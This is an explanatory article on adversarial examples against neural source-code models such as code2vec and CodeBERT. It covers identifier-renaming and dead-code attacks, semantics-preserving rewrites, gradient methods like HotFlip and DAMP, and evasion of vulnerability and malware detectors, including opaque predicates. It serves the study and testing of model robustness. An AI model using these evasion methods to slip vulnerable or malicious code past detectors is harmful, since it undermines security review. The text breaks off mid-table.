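# How adversarial examples for source-code models differ from those for images and text

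## What is an adversarial example, and what does a neural code model read?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Researchers first described the effect in image classifiers, where a barely perceptible change to the pixels can change the predicted label. It also occurs in code models, which are neural networks that take source code as input, for instance to detect vulnerabilities or recognise duplicate code. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) give an example in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, using code2vec, a model that predicts a method's name from its body. For a short Java method that sorts an array of integers, code2vec predicted "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. They then renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes` in all nine places where it occurs and changed nothing else.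 The method still sorts the array, but code2vec now predicted "contains", with a probability of 99.97%.

Renaming `array` to `mstyleids` in the same method changes the prediction to "get" (99.99%), and renaming it to `possiblematches` changes it to "indexOf" (86.99%). Keeping the name `array` but declaring an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` gives "escape" (100%). A person can see why `possiblematches` might hint at searching, but it is much harder to see what `ttypes` has to do with "contains". Three of these four wrong predictions have a higher probability than the correct one did, so a user who trusted only high-confidence outputs would still accept those three.

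### Why people look for them

Much of this work is software testing rather than attack. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) treats every adversarial example as a fault in the model. The tester runs the model on a program and on an equivalent rewrite. If the two predictions differ, at least one is wrong, so the tester can detect the fault without labeling the rewrite by hand. The tester can then add the rewrites that expose faults to the training data.

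Other researchers have an adversary in mind. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) present a renaming attack called ALERT and mention a user who writes vulnerable code and does not want a detector to flag it. Yefet and colleagues add a developer who wants a malware classifier to label malicious code as benign. They also show how an attack could plant a bug. In one C# program, a model correctly filled a blank in a method with the field `DestinationType`. After they renamed a local variable in a different method to `scsqbhj`, the model chose `SourceType` instead. The two fields have the same type, so the program still compiles but has a bug.

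The remaining motive is to mislead models that identify programmers by their coding style. An attack can hide a programmer's style or imitate someone else's. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 67 papers, describes an attack by Quiring and colleagues that misled such models 99% of the time. Imitating a particular developer worked less often, in 77.3% of attempts against one attribution system and 81.3% against another.

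A tester usually owns the model and can inspect everything in it, while an attacker often targets a model on somebody else's server and may also have to get the altered code past a human reviewer.

### The definition

Call the model under attack the victim model and write it M. For a program x, M gives each possible class a probability, and the class with the largest one is the prediction M(x). Let y be the correct answer. Tian and colleagues then define the search as one for a program x′ such that

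x′ ∈ ε and y = M(x) ≠ M(x′),

where ε is the set of all programs that obey the grammar of the language and behave as x does. The condition y = M(x) restricts the search to programs that the model gets right to begin with. Where the model is already wrong, a changed prediction would say little about robustness.

The requirement that x′ lie in ε is meant to keep y the correct answer. It does so for most tasks, because whether a function sorts a list or overflows a buffer depends on what the function does. The requirement suits authorship attribution less well, because a rewrite cannot change who wrote the original program but can remove the evidence of who did. If a model then names the wrong author, that is an error under the formula, but a more forgivable one than mistaking a sort for a search.

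Chen and colleagues write the altered input as x′ = x + η. This notation suits images, where η is a grid of small numbers to add to the pixel values. For code, η stands for a change to a token, a statement or a block of statements. The plus sign then doesn't mean literal addition, since 0.01 can't be added to a variable name.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can see

A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model makes any wrong prediction, M(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the adversary picks a wrong label in advance and succeeds only if M(x′) equals that label. The two kinds of attack are equivalent on a task with only two possible labels. The `ttypes` attack was targeted, since Yefet and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen "contains" before they looked for a name. They count a targeted attack as a failure if the prediction changes to a different wrong label, so targeted success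 rates tend to be lower. Their best success rates are 89% for targeted attacks and 94% for non-targeted ones.

A white-box attack can read the victim model's weights and compute gradients, that is, work out how the model's error would respond to a small change in its input. A black-box attack sees only outputs. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, divide black-box attacks further:

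- Transfer-based attacks train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result also fools the victim.
- Score-based attacks send programs to the victim and use the confidence that comes back with each label. Each such call is a query.
- Decision-based attacks also send queries but get back a bare label.

Their survey lists thirteen works on score-based attacks and only one on a decision-based attack, although it describes the decision-based setting as the more practical one. Most of the published black-box methods, in their original form, would not work against a service that returns only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable".

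The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is also not strict. Yefet and colleagues defend their white-box assumption by pointing out that an attacker could query a model, train an imitation on its answers and compute gradients on the imitation. But in their own tests, they found no significant evidence that adversarial examples transfer between models trained on the same data. The survey cites later studies in which transfer succeeded, so the question was still open when Yefet and colleagues wrote.

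The usual measure of an attack is its success rate:

attack success rate = (correctly handled inputs for which the attack finds an x′) ÷ (correctly handled inputs it was tried on).

Papers report an attack's success in different ways, and two percentages under the same name may measure different things. Tian and colleagues refer to the faults an attack reveals. Yefet and colleagues report robustness, the share of predictions that survive the attack, so the 6% robustness of code2vec under their non-targeted renaming attack is a success rate of 94%. They excluded methods with no local variables or arguments, which renaming cannot affect, so the 94% covers only methods that were open to attack. Chen and colleagues use "attack success rate" for backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training. For models that write comments describing a program, they define a separate "success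 rate", which is the relative drop in how closely the model's comment matches a reference comment, multiplied by the share of altered programs that compile.

### From program text to vectors

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program must first be converted into numbers. The simplest method treats code as text and splits it into tokens. Programmers invent names freely, so no fixed vocabulary could hold them all. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two widely used code models, therefore split unfamiliar names into subword tokens, which are fragments in the vocabulary. Yang, Shi and colleagues give the example of `index2dict`, which becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. A very long variable name becomes many tokens and takes up more of the input, which by itself can shift the prediction.

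Other models receive the program's structure. A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest. For example, a method may contain a loop, whose condition contains two names and a comparison sign. A control-flow graph records which statement can run after which. A data-flow graph links each use of a variable to the places its value came from.

Renaming `array` to `ttypes` leaves the shape of all three representations unchanged, but it can still fool a model that reads structure, because designers also include names for the information they carry. In code2vec, names appear at the ends of the paths through the syntax tree, and GraphCodeBERT reads ordinary tokens alongside the data-flow graph. When Yang, Shi and colleagues attacked the pre-trained models CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT by renaming variables, the attacks succeeded more often against GraphCodeBERT on two of three tasks.

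Whatever the format, the first layer of the network is usually an embedding layer, a large table with one row of numbers, learned in training, for each symbol in the vocabulary. The model looks up the row for `array` and from then on works with that row, a vector, instead of the word. In *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017), Allamanis and colleagues describe this as a function from code elements to D-dimensional vectors, where distance can express how similar two elements are. Renaming a local variable gives the model a different vector everywhere the variable occurs, even though a Java compiler treats the name as an arbitrary label and accepts any other valid name that doesn't clash with an existing one.

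The choice of symbols also determines which names an attack can try. The code2vec model has a vocabulary of whole names, so a replacement has to be a name from its training data, such as `ttypes`. The model in the C# case builds a name's vector from its characters, so an attacker can use any string of characters, even `scsqbhj`.

### The models and the tasks

Four models recur in this literature.

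Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained *code2vec* on 14 million methods to predict method names. The model breaks a method's syntax tree into a collection of paths and combines them into a single vector for the whole method.

CodeBERT (Feng et al., 2020) is a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Its developers trained it on code paired with natural-language descriptions, partly by hiding tokens and having it predict them. GraphCodeBERT has the same architecture but also takes the data-flow graph as input. CodeT5 (2021) turns one text into another, so it can summarise, translate or repair code as well as classify it.

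The last three are pre-trained, meaning they first learn general patterns from a large body of code. Researchers then fine-tune them by training them further on a smaller dataset for one task. In most experiments, the victim is one of these fine-tuned models.

The table lists the tasks. The dataset size for method names comes from Yefet and colleagues, the sizes for authorship come from *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* by Pan, Ma and colleagues (2026), and the rest come from Chen and colleagues.

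| Task | Question for the model | Typical data |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | Does this function contain a security flaw? | Devign: about 26,000 C functions |
| Clone detection | Do these two fragments do the same thing? | BigCloneBench: 6 million true and 260,000 false pairs, in Java |
| Authorship attribution | Which of these programmers wrote this? | Google Code Jam: 660 Python programs, 70 authors |
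| Functionality classification | Which problem does this program solve? | Open Judge: 52,000 C and C++ files, 104 problems |
| Defect prediction | Does this program contain a bug? | Varies; some papers use Devign under this name |
| Method-name prediction | What is this method called? | Java-large: over 16 million methods |

Tian and colleagues ran CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on each of the first five tasks, for fifteen victim models in total, while code2vec performs the last task. The number of possible answers varies from two in vulnerability prediction to about 200,000 method names for code2vec. Yefet and colleagues think this is one reason why code2vec was so much easier to fool than the graph-based models they attacked, which chose among only two to five variables. The models also differed in depth and size, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of answers,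 but a success rate on one task is still a poor guide to the success rate on another.

All four models date from 2018 to 2021 and are small by present standards. CodeBERT has 12 layers and 128 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to *PTM4Tag+* (2024), a study that used it to suggest tags for programming questions. Generative large language models, which are many times larger and can write code as well as read it, now do most such work. Chen and colleagues called this change a paradigm shift in 2024, but the research they reviewed had barely begun to use the newer models. In their list of victim models, 24 studies used CodeBERT and one used GPT-4.

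## What must stay the same when a program, an image or a sentence is altered?

An attacker needs a way to tell which changes to an input don't change its correct answer. For images, researchers limit the size of the change. For text, they rely on people to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same. For code, the altered program must parse, compile and behave exactly as it did before.

### The limits on each kind of input

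A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually integers from 0 to 255. The most common rule lets an attacker move every number by at most a small amount ε. If δ is the grid of changes, the rule is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

which means that the largest single change is no bigger than ε. With ε = 8, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A few lines of code can check this, and nobody has to look at the picture. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that the bound exists to stop an image from becoming an image of something else. It is a crude stand-in for that aim, because it also forbids many harmless changes. Sliding a photograph of a cat one pixel to the left can change some values by far more than 8, and it is still a photograph of a cat.

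A sentence has no pixel values to change slightly, so most attacks on text replace whole words. TextFooler (2019) and BERT-Attack (2020) are two well-known early examples. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to find the ones the model relies on most, then tries near-synonyms for them. It rejects a replacement if it is a different part of speech, or if a second model rates the new sentence as too different from the original. BERT-Attack gets its replacements from BERT, a language model that predicts which words fit a given place in a sentence. Neither method guarantees that the meaning stays the same. For example, "good" and "bad" both fit into "the film was ___", but swapping them changes the correct label of a review. Researchers therefore ask human readers whether the meaning is still the same, and readers can disagree.

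Text can also remain understandable despite mistakes that would break code. Some attacks on text insert typos, and a person still understands "the flim was good", but a compiler rejects `retrun`. *CodeAttack* (2022), which compares several attacks on models that translate between C# and Java, shows how careless word swaps can damage a program. In one altered method, `public override void WriteByte` became `audiences revoked canceling WriteByte`. Another version lost the method's name, and a third changed the type `byte` to `bytes`, which is not a built-in C# type. *CodeAttack* treats correct syntax as a useful sign of quality but does not require it, on the grounds that its attack concerns how people read code rather than how it runs. Under the definition Tian and colleagues use, a program that no longer parses is not an adversarial example.

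| | Images | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Pixel values | Words or characters | Names, statements, blocks of statements |
| What must hold | No value moves by more than ε | The meaning stays the same | The program parses, compiles and behaves as before |
| How to check it | Arithmetic | Human readers, or a similarity score as a substitute | Parser and compiler, then a proof or tests |
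| Can one spot change alone? | Yes | Usually | Often not, since a new name must appear everywhere the old one did |
| What a small slip does | Makes the noise slightly more visible | Makes the sentence clumsy or changes its meaning | Stops the program from compiling or gives it a bug |

For some tasks, identical behaviour is also not enough. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021), by Zhou and colleagues, studies models that write a comment describing a program. One example is a function called `avg_velocity` that returns `distance/time`. Renaming the function to `density` and its arguments to `mass` and `volume` leaves the calculation unchanged, but "computes the average velocity" is no longer a good comment. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues choose each replacement name from the five closest in meaning to the original, as measured by word embeddings. An attack on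 a comment-writing model therefore has to preserve meaning as well as behaviour, much as an attack on text has to preserve meaning.

### Why attacks do not test for equivalence

In principle, an attacker could change a program at random and keep only the versions equivalent to the original. The trouble is that no algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs. To see why, imagine a checker that always gives the right answer. Take any program P and write two more:

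- Program A runs P, discards its output, and then prints 1.
- Program B prints 1.

A and B behave the same if P eventually stops, but they differ if P runs forever, because A then never prints anything. The checker's result for A and B would show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

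Some cases are still easy to judge. For example, `x + x` and `2 * x` clearly give the same integer. Tests can also help, and Pierazzi and colleagues define two programs as equivalent relative to a test suite if they agree on every test in it. But a test suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and two functions can agree on all of those and still differ on another.

Most attacks on source-code models start from rewrite rules. Someone shows once that a rule preserves a program's behaviour under certain conditions, and the attack applies it wherever those conditions hold. If each step preserves behaviour, any sequence of steps does too, so the attacker never has to compare the original and altered programs in full.

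The conditions can also be hard to check. For example, a rule may require that a function call change nothing outside the function, which is undecidable in general. A conservative tool skips the rewrite when it cannot verify the condition, so it misses some valid programs, but those it produces are still safe.

### The rewrites and their side conditions

*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) collects 94 different semantics-preserving transformations from 28 publications. Renaming variables is the most common and appears in 25 of the publications. Inserting dead code appears in twelve, adding an unused variable in ten, and turning `for` loops into `while` loops in nine. Many of the others appear only once.

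Identifier renaming must replace a name everywhere it refers to the same variable, and nowhere else. The new name must also be legal, so `for` and `2nd` are out, and it must not clash with a name already in use. Consider this Python function:

```
def mean(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        total += x
    return total / n
```

For the list 2, 4, 6 it returns 12 / 3 = 4. Suppose a tool renames `total` to `n`, which is already the name for the length of the list:

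```
def mean(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        n += x
    return n / n
```

Now the function returns 12 / 12 = 1. Python gives no warning, because assigning to `n` twice is legal. In C or Java, the same mistake would usually declare one name twice, and the compiler would reject it. But if a Java method reads a field called `count` and the attack renames a local variable to `count`, the method may still compile and read the local variable instead of the field.

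CODA, the attack by Tian and colleagues, avoids name clashes within a program by using only replacement names that do not occur in it. But a tool given only one function cannot check for clashes with names in the rest of the file. Renaming a function is even harder because every caller must change too.

Structure transformations need more care. A `for` loop has a starting statement, a condition and an update, and the usual recipe for a `while` loop moves the update to the end of the body. That fails if the body contains `continue`, which skips the rest of the current pass. This C loop adds up the numbers from 0 to 4 but leaves out 2:

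```
for (int i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    sum += i;
}
```

If `sum` starts at 0, it ends at 0 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. The naive rewrite is:

```
int i = 0;
while (i < 5) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    sum += i;
    i++;
}
```

When `i` reaches 2, `continue` jumps back to the condition without running `i++`, so `i` stays at 2 and the loop never ends. In the original `for` loop, `continue` still runs the update before the next pass. A correct tool therefore also puts `i++` before the `continue`, or leaves such loops unchanged. `break` causes no problem, since it skips the update in both kinds of loop. The rewrite also moves `int i` outside the loop, where it may clash with another `i`, so a careful tool wraps the result in its own braces.

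One of CODA's branch rewrites replaces an `if`-`else` with two separate `if` statements, the second of which tests the opposite condition. This is safe only if the first branch cannot change the condition. For example, if x starts at 5, `if (x > 0) x = -1; else x = 1;` sets x to −1. After the rewrite, the first `if` sets x to −1, which makes the second condition true, so x ends up as 1. Storing the result of the original test in a new variable and using it in both `if` statements fixes this, provided the variable's name is not already in use.

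Whether rewriting an operator preserves a program's behavior can depend on the surrounding code. Replacing `i++` with `i += 1` is harmless in a standalone statement. Inside `a[i++] = 0`, the original uses the old value of `i` to pick the array position, while `i += 1` would use the new one. The statement `x *= y + 1` needs brackets when expanded, as in `x = x * (y + 1)`. With x = 2 and y = 3, this gives 8, while `x = x * y + 1` gives 7. If the left side contains a function call, as in `a[next()] += 1`, the expanded form calls the function twice.

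CODA can also replace a constant with a variable, for example by adding the line `int base = 10;` and changing `n % 10` to `n % base`. Tian and colleagues point out that the new variable's name must differ from every existing variable name. The variable also needs the right type, since an `int` cannot hold 0.5. Some places do not accept variables, such as the labels of a `switch` statement in C.

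Dead-code insertion is the most flexible option, because code that never runs can contain almost anything that compiles. *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a version that declares a string variable containing a line of code from another program. The compiler treats the string's contents as plain text, but a code model processes them as it does the program's other tokens. The attack adds `_2` to the variable's name to make a clash less likely, which is less reliable than checking for one.

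Inserted code that does run, such as the declaration of an unused variable, must meet stricter conditions. It must not change an existing variable, raise an error, produce output or return early. Its position also matters, since Java rejects a statement placed directly after a `return`. Five of the publications that Hort and colleagues reviewed add print statements. A print statement that runs changes the program's output but not its return value, so whether it preserves behaviour depends on whether printed output counts as behaviour.

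Yefet and colleagues used only renaming variables and adding dead code because they could do both without analysing what the program does. They left out reordering statements, which requires knowing that neither statement depends on the other. For example, swapping `a = b;` and `b = 0;` makes `a` zero.

### How often the altered code is invalid

Published transformations meant to preserve a program's behaviour fail more often than their descriptions suggest. Hort and colleagues took 39 transformations from the code released with four publications and applied them to C functions from the Devign dataset. They inspected up to 20 altered functions for each transformation by hand. For 23 of the 39, they found at least one function whose behaviour had changed. Those 23 included every transformation taken from NatGen, one of the four sources.

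Some of the failures came from code that the rules' designers had not anticipated. One renaming tool did not account for assembly code embedded in C functions. Another rule moved the declaration of a loop variable into the loop, turning `int i; for (i = 0; ...)` into `for (int i = 0; ...)`. Any later loop that also uses `i` then refers to a variable that no longer exists.

Although 23 of the 39 rules failed, one bad function was enough to exclude a rule, so a rule that failed could still be right most of the time. Hort and colleagues also applied the rules to a new dataset, Devign, which contains only single functions, while some of the rules had originally been used on complete files. The original experiments may therefore have had fewer errors. But a check of 20 functions can miss rare mistakes, so the 16 rules that passed may still be wrong in some cases.

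Those 16 rules still changed the predictions of two vulnerability detectors in 49% of cases, a figure that includes functions the detectors had already misclassified. Most of the edits that applied widely were simple ones involving whitespace, comments and dead code. Broken programs therefore don't fully explain the models' sensitivity.

Compilation is easier to check than behaviour. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports a test on 1,434 C functions that had all compiled before the attack. After renaming, 1,303 (90.9%) still compiled. The other 131 failed because the new names clashed with names from standard headers, such as `size_t` and `malloc`. The test added six of these headers to every function, so some of the clashes might not occur in the functions' original files. Every function still compiled after changes to comments, preprocessor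 lines and branches that never run. The test did not run any of the programs, so it would miss an error like the one in `mean`.

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did run some of the altered code. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* they present Strike, an attack that asks a large language model to rewrite blocks of code and then renames identifiers. The language model has instructions to preserve behaviour, but nothing guarantees that it will. Strike therefore checks the results afterwards. For reordered statements, for example, it requires that the same statements are all still there and that none has moved ahead of another it appears to depend on. The checks gave these results:

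| Change | Passed | Failed | Could not be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Dead-code insertion | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Statement reordering | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Replacing loops and branches | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |

Duan and colleagues then put altered functions back into their original files, compiled them and ran them. The programs came from Juliet, a collection of C test programs with known flaws. A vulnerable program had to fail in the same way as before, and a harmless one had to produce the same output. Against CodeBERT, the attack's success rate fell from 98.82% to 97.57% when they stopped counting altered programs that behaved differently. The drops for two other models were similarly small.

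These rates exclude every case that the researchers could not compile, run or judge reliably, although failures to compile should count against an attack. For CodeBERT, 1,538 of 1,742 cases remained. If all 204 excluded cases were invalid, the success rate would be about 86%. The true figure is probably higher, since some of the original programs may also have been impossible to run.

The paper reports that its vulnerability dataset has 21,854 training, 2,732 validation and 2,732 test functions, and that CodeBERT's accuracy is 63.76%. Tian and colleagues report the same four numbers for a dataset taken from two C projects, and Hort and colleagues give the same total, 27,318, as the size of Devign. It is hard to see how Juliet could produce the same figures, so the result of the execution test deserves some caution until someone repeats it.

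Attacks on malware detectors raise a similar issue. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that inserts pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones. When they calculated its success rate, they left out apps that crashed their program-analysis tool, regarding the crashes as bugs in a research prototype. Excluding these apps is reasonable for judging whether the idea works, but a real attacker with the same tool would succeed less often.

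Invalid programs can inflate an attack's success rate, because any changed prediction counts as a success. If an attack reports an 80% success rate but a tenth of its successes do not compile, excluding those leaves 72%. The true rate could be higher, because the attack usually stops at the first program that fools the model and might have found a valid one had it continued. Zhou and colleagues correct for invalid programs in their success rate for attacks on comment-writing models.

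Programs that compile but behave differently are a worse problem because the model may be right to change its answer. The naive `while` loop above never ends, which is a bug. A defect detector that labelled the `for` loop clean and the `while` loop defective would be correct both times, but the attack would count as a success. If a tester then added the faulty loop to the training data with the label "clean", the model would learn to label a real defect as clean.

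### What code offers the attacker in return

The strict rule for code helps the attacker. As long as each rewrite is valid, an attacker can rename every local variable and rewrite every loop, and the program will still give the same output for every input. An image attacker cannot keep adding noise, because the total soon exceeds the limit ε. In text, each swapped word may change the meaning, so the risk grows as more words in a sentence are swapped.

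This makes the attack space very large. For example, a function might have ten local variables, each with a list of 1,000 unused names, and no name on more than one list. The variables can then be renamed in 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, ways without changing the function's behaviour. No attack can try more than a tiny fraction of these, so much of the research is about how to search them.

Renaming a variable also means changing its name everywhere it appears. When Yefet and colleagues renamed `array` to `ttypes`, nine tokens changed. A single choice therefore has more influence on the prediction, but the attacker has less control because they cannot keep the old name in one place where it would help. In a sentence, an attacker can replace one occurrence of a word and leave the others alone, but has to make each further change separately and keep the text readable.

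### Behaviour is only one of four constraints

An altered program that behaves correctly may still be useless to an attacker if a reviewer finds it suspicious or a cleanup tool undoes the change. Pierazzi and colleagues' general framework covers these cases. They distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs and images, from the feature space, which contains the vectors the model processes. A function φ turns an object z into its vector x = φ(z). The attacker has to produce a real object whose vector causes the model to make a mistake.

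They name four constraints on the way from the original object to the altered one:

- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. An attack may, for instance, allow adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the original and altered objects agree on a chosen set of tests.
- Plausibility means that the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
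- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever automatic steps come before the model, such as image compression or the removal of dead code.

A change to a program can meet some constraints and fail others. Adding the unused variable `upperhexdigits` made code2vec predict "escape" for a sorting method. The declaration is easy to add and the method still sorts, but a reviewer could well wonder what the variable is for, and a tool that deletes unused variables would remove the whole attack. Renaming `array` to `ttypes` survives that tool, although one that replaces all local names with standard ones would undo it. Yang and colleagues designed their renaming attack, ALERT, to produce names that developers find natural.

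In their own Android attack, Pierazzi and colleagues had to keep preprocessing from removing the borrowed code. That code must never run, because it might interfere with the malware, but a cleanup tool deletes code that it can prove will never run. They therefore put the code behind an opaque predicate, a condition that the attacker knows to be false but that an analysis tool has trouble evaluating. A simple example is `if (n * (n + 1) % 2 == 1)`. One of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so their product is even and the condition never holds. A tool that only looks for the literal word `false` would not remove the code.

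These constraints also make it harder to reach the vector that an attacker wants. Suppose a calculation in feature space shows that adding δ\* to x would fool the model. To add the corresponding feature to an app, the attacker may have to insert a call to a system function, which also needs parameters and imports. Those additions change the vector too. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the altered program z′ has the vector

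φ(z′) = x + δ\* + η.

The attacker does not freely choose the side effects η, which can help or hurt the attack. Pierazzi and colleagues put η at zero for the attacks on images and text in their comparison, close to zero for an attack that rewrites source code to disguise its author, and above zero for their Android attack. Renaming can also have side effects if the new name splits into more subword tokens than the old one. Replacing a one-token name with a three-token name in ten places makes the input 20 tokens longer. CodeBERT reads at most 512 tokens, so in a long function this could push the last few lines past that limit.

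Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an altered object can fool the model only if some allowed change to the vector would fool it. This condition is not sufficient, because there may be no valid program with the required vector. They prove that it becomes sufficient if the attacker can produce every allowed change to the vector with a real object. Image attackers can nearly do this, since they can set each pixel independently and only have to round the values to whole numbers. Someone attacking a code model may calculate an ideal vector for a variable and find that no name in the vocabulary has it.

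## Can gradient attacks be made to work on source code?

Gradient attacks work on source code as long as the attacker uses the gradient to choose names and other single tokens. A name can't meaningfully be changed by a small amount, so the attacker uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing it with another name in the vocabulary, a method that comes from research on text. The gradient can't provide this estimate for rewrites such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, so attacks that use them have to try them one by one.

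### Why the image method breaks

The simplest gradient attack on images is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014. It uses the loss J, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is a list of slopes, and adjusts the model's weights so that the loss falls. The attack leaves the weights alone, computes a slope for each pixel value and moves every value in the direction that raises the loss:

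x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the correct answer, and the sign is +1 for a positive slope and −1 for a negative one. Suppose three pixels have values of 120, 64 and 200 and slopes of 0.02, −0.5 and 0.003. With ε = 8, the values become 128, 56 and 208. The attack works because many tiny effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If their slopes average 0.00001 in size, moving each value by 8 raises the loss by about 12, provided the slopes stay roughly constant over such a small change.

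The names in a program can't be changed by small amounts, as pixel values can. A model receives the name `array` as a row number in its embedding table, say 4,217, and there is no row 4,217.1. If the model rounded to the nearest row, nothing would change until the number passed 4,217.5, when the input would switch to a different name. The gradient with respect to the row number would therefore be zero almost everywhere. The order of the rows is also arbitrary, so row 4,218 may hold an unrelated name.

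The attacker could instead compute the gradient for the embedding vector, which can vary smoothly. But a slightly shifted vector matches no row in the embedding table, so it doesn't correspond to any name. The attacker could pick the name whose vector is nearest, but Yefet and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed to be the best step.

### Estimating the effect of a new name

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, solved this problem for text. They represent each symbol as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the symbol's own position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same row as looking it up. The advantage is that the gradient now contains a slope for every symbol in the vocabulary, including those that do not occur in the input. Replacing symbol a with symbol b turns a 1 into a 0 at a and a 0 into a 1 at b, so the estimated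 change in the loss is

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂v_b − ∂J/∂v_a = (e_b − e_a) · g,

where v is the one-hot vector, e_a and e_b are the embedding vectors of the two symbols, and g is the gradient for the embedding at that place in the input. This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it uses only slopes.

Take a model whose embeddings have just two numbers. The current name, `total`, is at (1, 0), and the gradient g there is (−1, 2). The attacker has two candidates:

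| Name | Embedding | Slope (embedding · g) | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` (current) | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| `key` | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 − (−1) = +3 |
| `sum` | (2, 0) | −2 | −2 − (−1) = −1 |

The attacker wants to raise the loss, so they try `key`. Shifting the embedding and picking the nearest name would have worked less well. A step of one tenth of the gradient leads to (0.9, 0.2), where the nearest name is still `total`. The next nearest is `sum`, at a distance of 1.12 compared with 1.20 for `key`, but `sum` is estimated to lower the loss.

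An attacker can rank the whole vocabulary this way with one run of the model and one gradient computation. Without the gradient, ranking 15,000 candidate names for a single variable would take 15,000 runs.

The estimate can also be badly wrong. With ε = 8, a pixel value moves by about 3% of its range, but a new name replaces the whole vector. Suppose that on the straight line from `total` to `key` the loss changes by 3t − 5t², where t runs from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is 3, so the estimate predicts that the loss will rise by 3. A tenth of the way along, the loss has risen by 0.25, but at `key` it has fallen by 2. Attacks therefore use the estimate to decide which names to try, then run the model on the altered program to measure the actual loss. When an attack makes several changes, it helps to compute a new gradient after each one, as HotFlip's search does.

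When a variable occurs more than once, each occurrence has its own gradient. Renaming the variable changes the embedding by the same amount, e_b − e_a, at every occurrence, so the attacker can add the gradients. Suppose `total` occurs a second time, with the gradient (2, −1). The gradients then add up to (1, 1). The estimate for `key` drops to 0, because a gain of 3 at one occurrence is canceled by a loss of 3 at the other. The estimate for `sum` rises to +1, so `sum` is now the better choice. Adding the gradients ignores any interaction between the occurrences, which is another reason to check the result.

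HotFlip's results show why this method suits code. Against a news classifier that reads individual characters, changing "mood" to "mooP" in one article moved the prediction from World (57%) to Science and Technology (95%). With up to 10% of the characters changed, the attack fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues required a confidence of at least 0.9 in the wrong answer. Swapping whole words was much harder because a replacement had to be close in meaning and the same part of speech. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, 2% of the film reviews that the model had classified correctly. For most code tasks, an attacker can rename a local variable without following such rules, and so can choose from almost the whole vocabulary.

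### DAMP

DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs) is the attack with which Yefet and colleagues found `ttypes`. A non-targeted attack raises the loss for the correct answer y, and a targeted attack lowers the loss for the label that the adversary wants, y_bad:

- Non-targeted: v′ = v + η · ∇ᵥJ(θ, c, y)
- Targeted: v′ = v − η · ∇ᵥJ(θ, c, y_bad)

Here c is the program, v is the one-hot vector of the variable's current name, and η is the step size. The result v′ is no longer one-hot. Yefet and colleagues call it a distribution over names, although its entries can be negative and need not add up to 1. DAMP then picks the name with the largest entry (the argmax).

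In the example with a single occurrence of `total`, v is (1, 0, 0) and the gradient is (−1, 2, −2), in the order of the table. With η = 1, v′ is (0, 2, −2) and the argmax is `key`. With η = 0.1, v′ is (0.9, 0.2, −0.2) and the argmax is still `total`. The attack therefore has to use a step large enough to change the name, or exclude the current name from the argmax. The step size does not affect the order of the other names, which is the same as HotFlip's.

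DAMP checks that the new name does not clash with another, renames the variable throughout the program, and runs the model. If the attack has not succeeded, it computes a new gradient from the new name and repeats. It can also follow several of the highest-ranked names at each step, which makes it a breadth-first search. For code2vec, it followed two names from each point for two steps, so it tried at most 2 + 4 = 6 new names for a variable. To attack with dead code, DAMP declares an unused variable with a random name at the end of the method and then searches for a better name in the same way.

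The attack is not guaranteed to succeed, because the loss is not convex and some labels may be impossible to produce with any name. The table gives its success rates alongside those of baselines that had the same number of attempts but used no gradients. GGNN and GNN-FiLM are graph neural networks that choose which variable belongs in a blank, as in the C# example with `scsqbhj`.

| Victim model | Attack | Goal | DAMP | Random choice |
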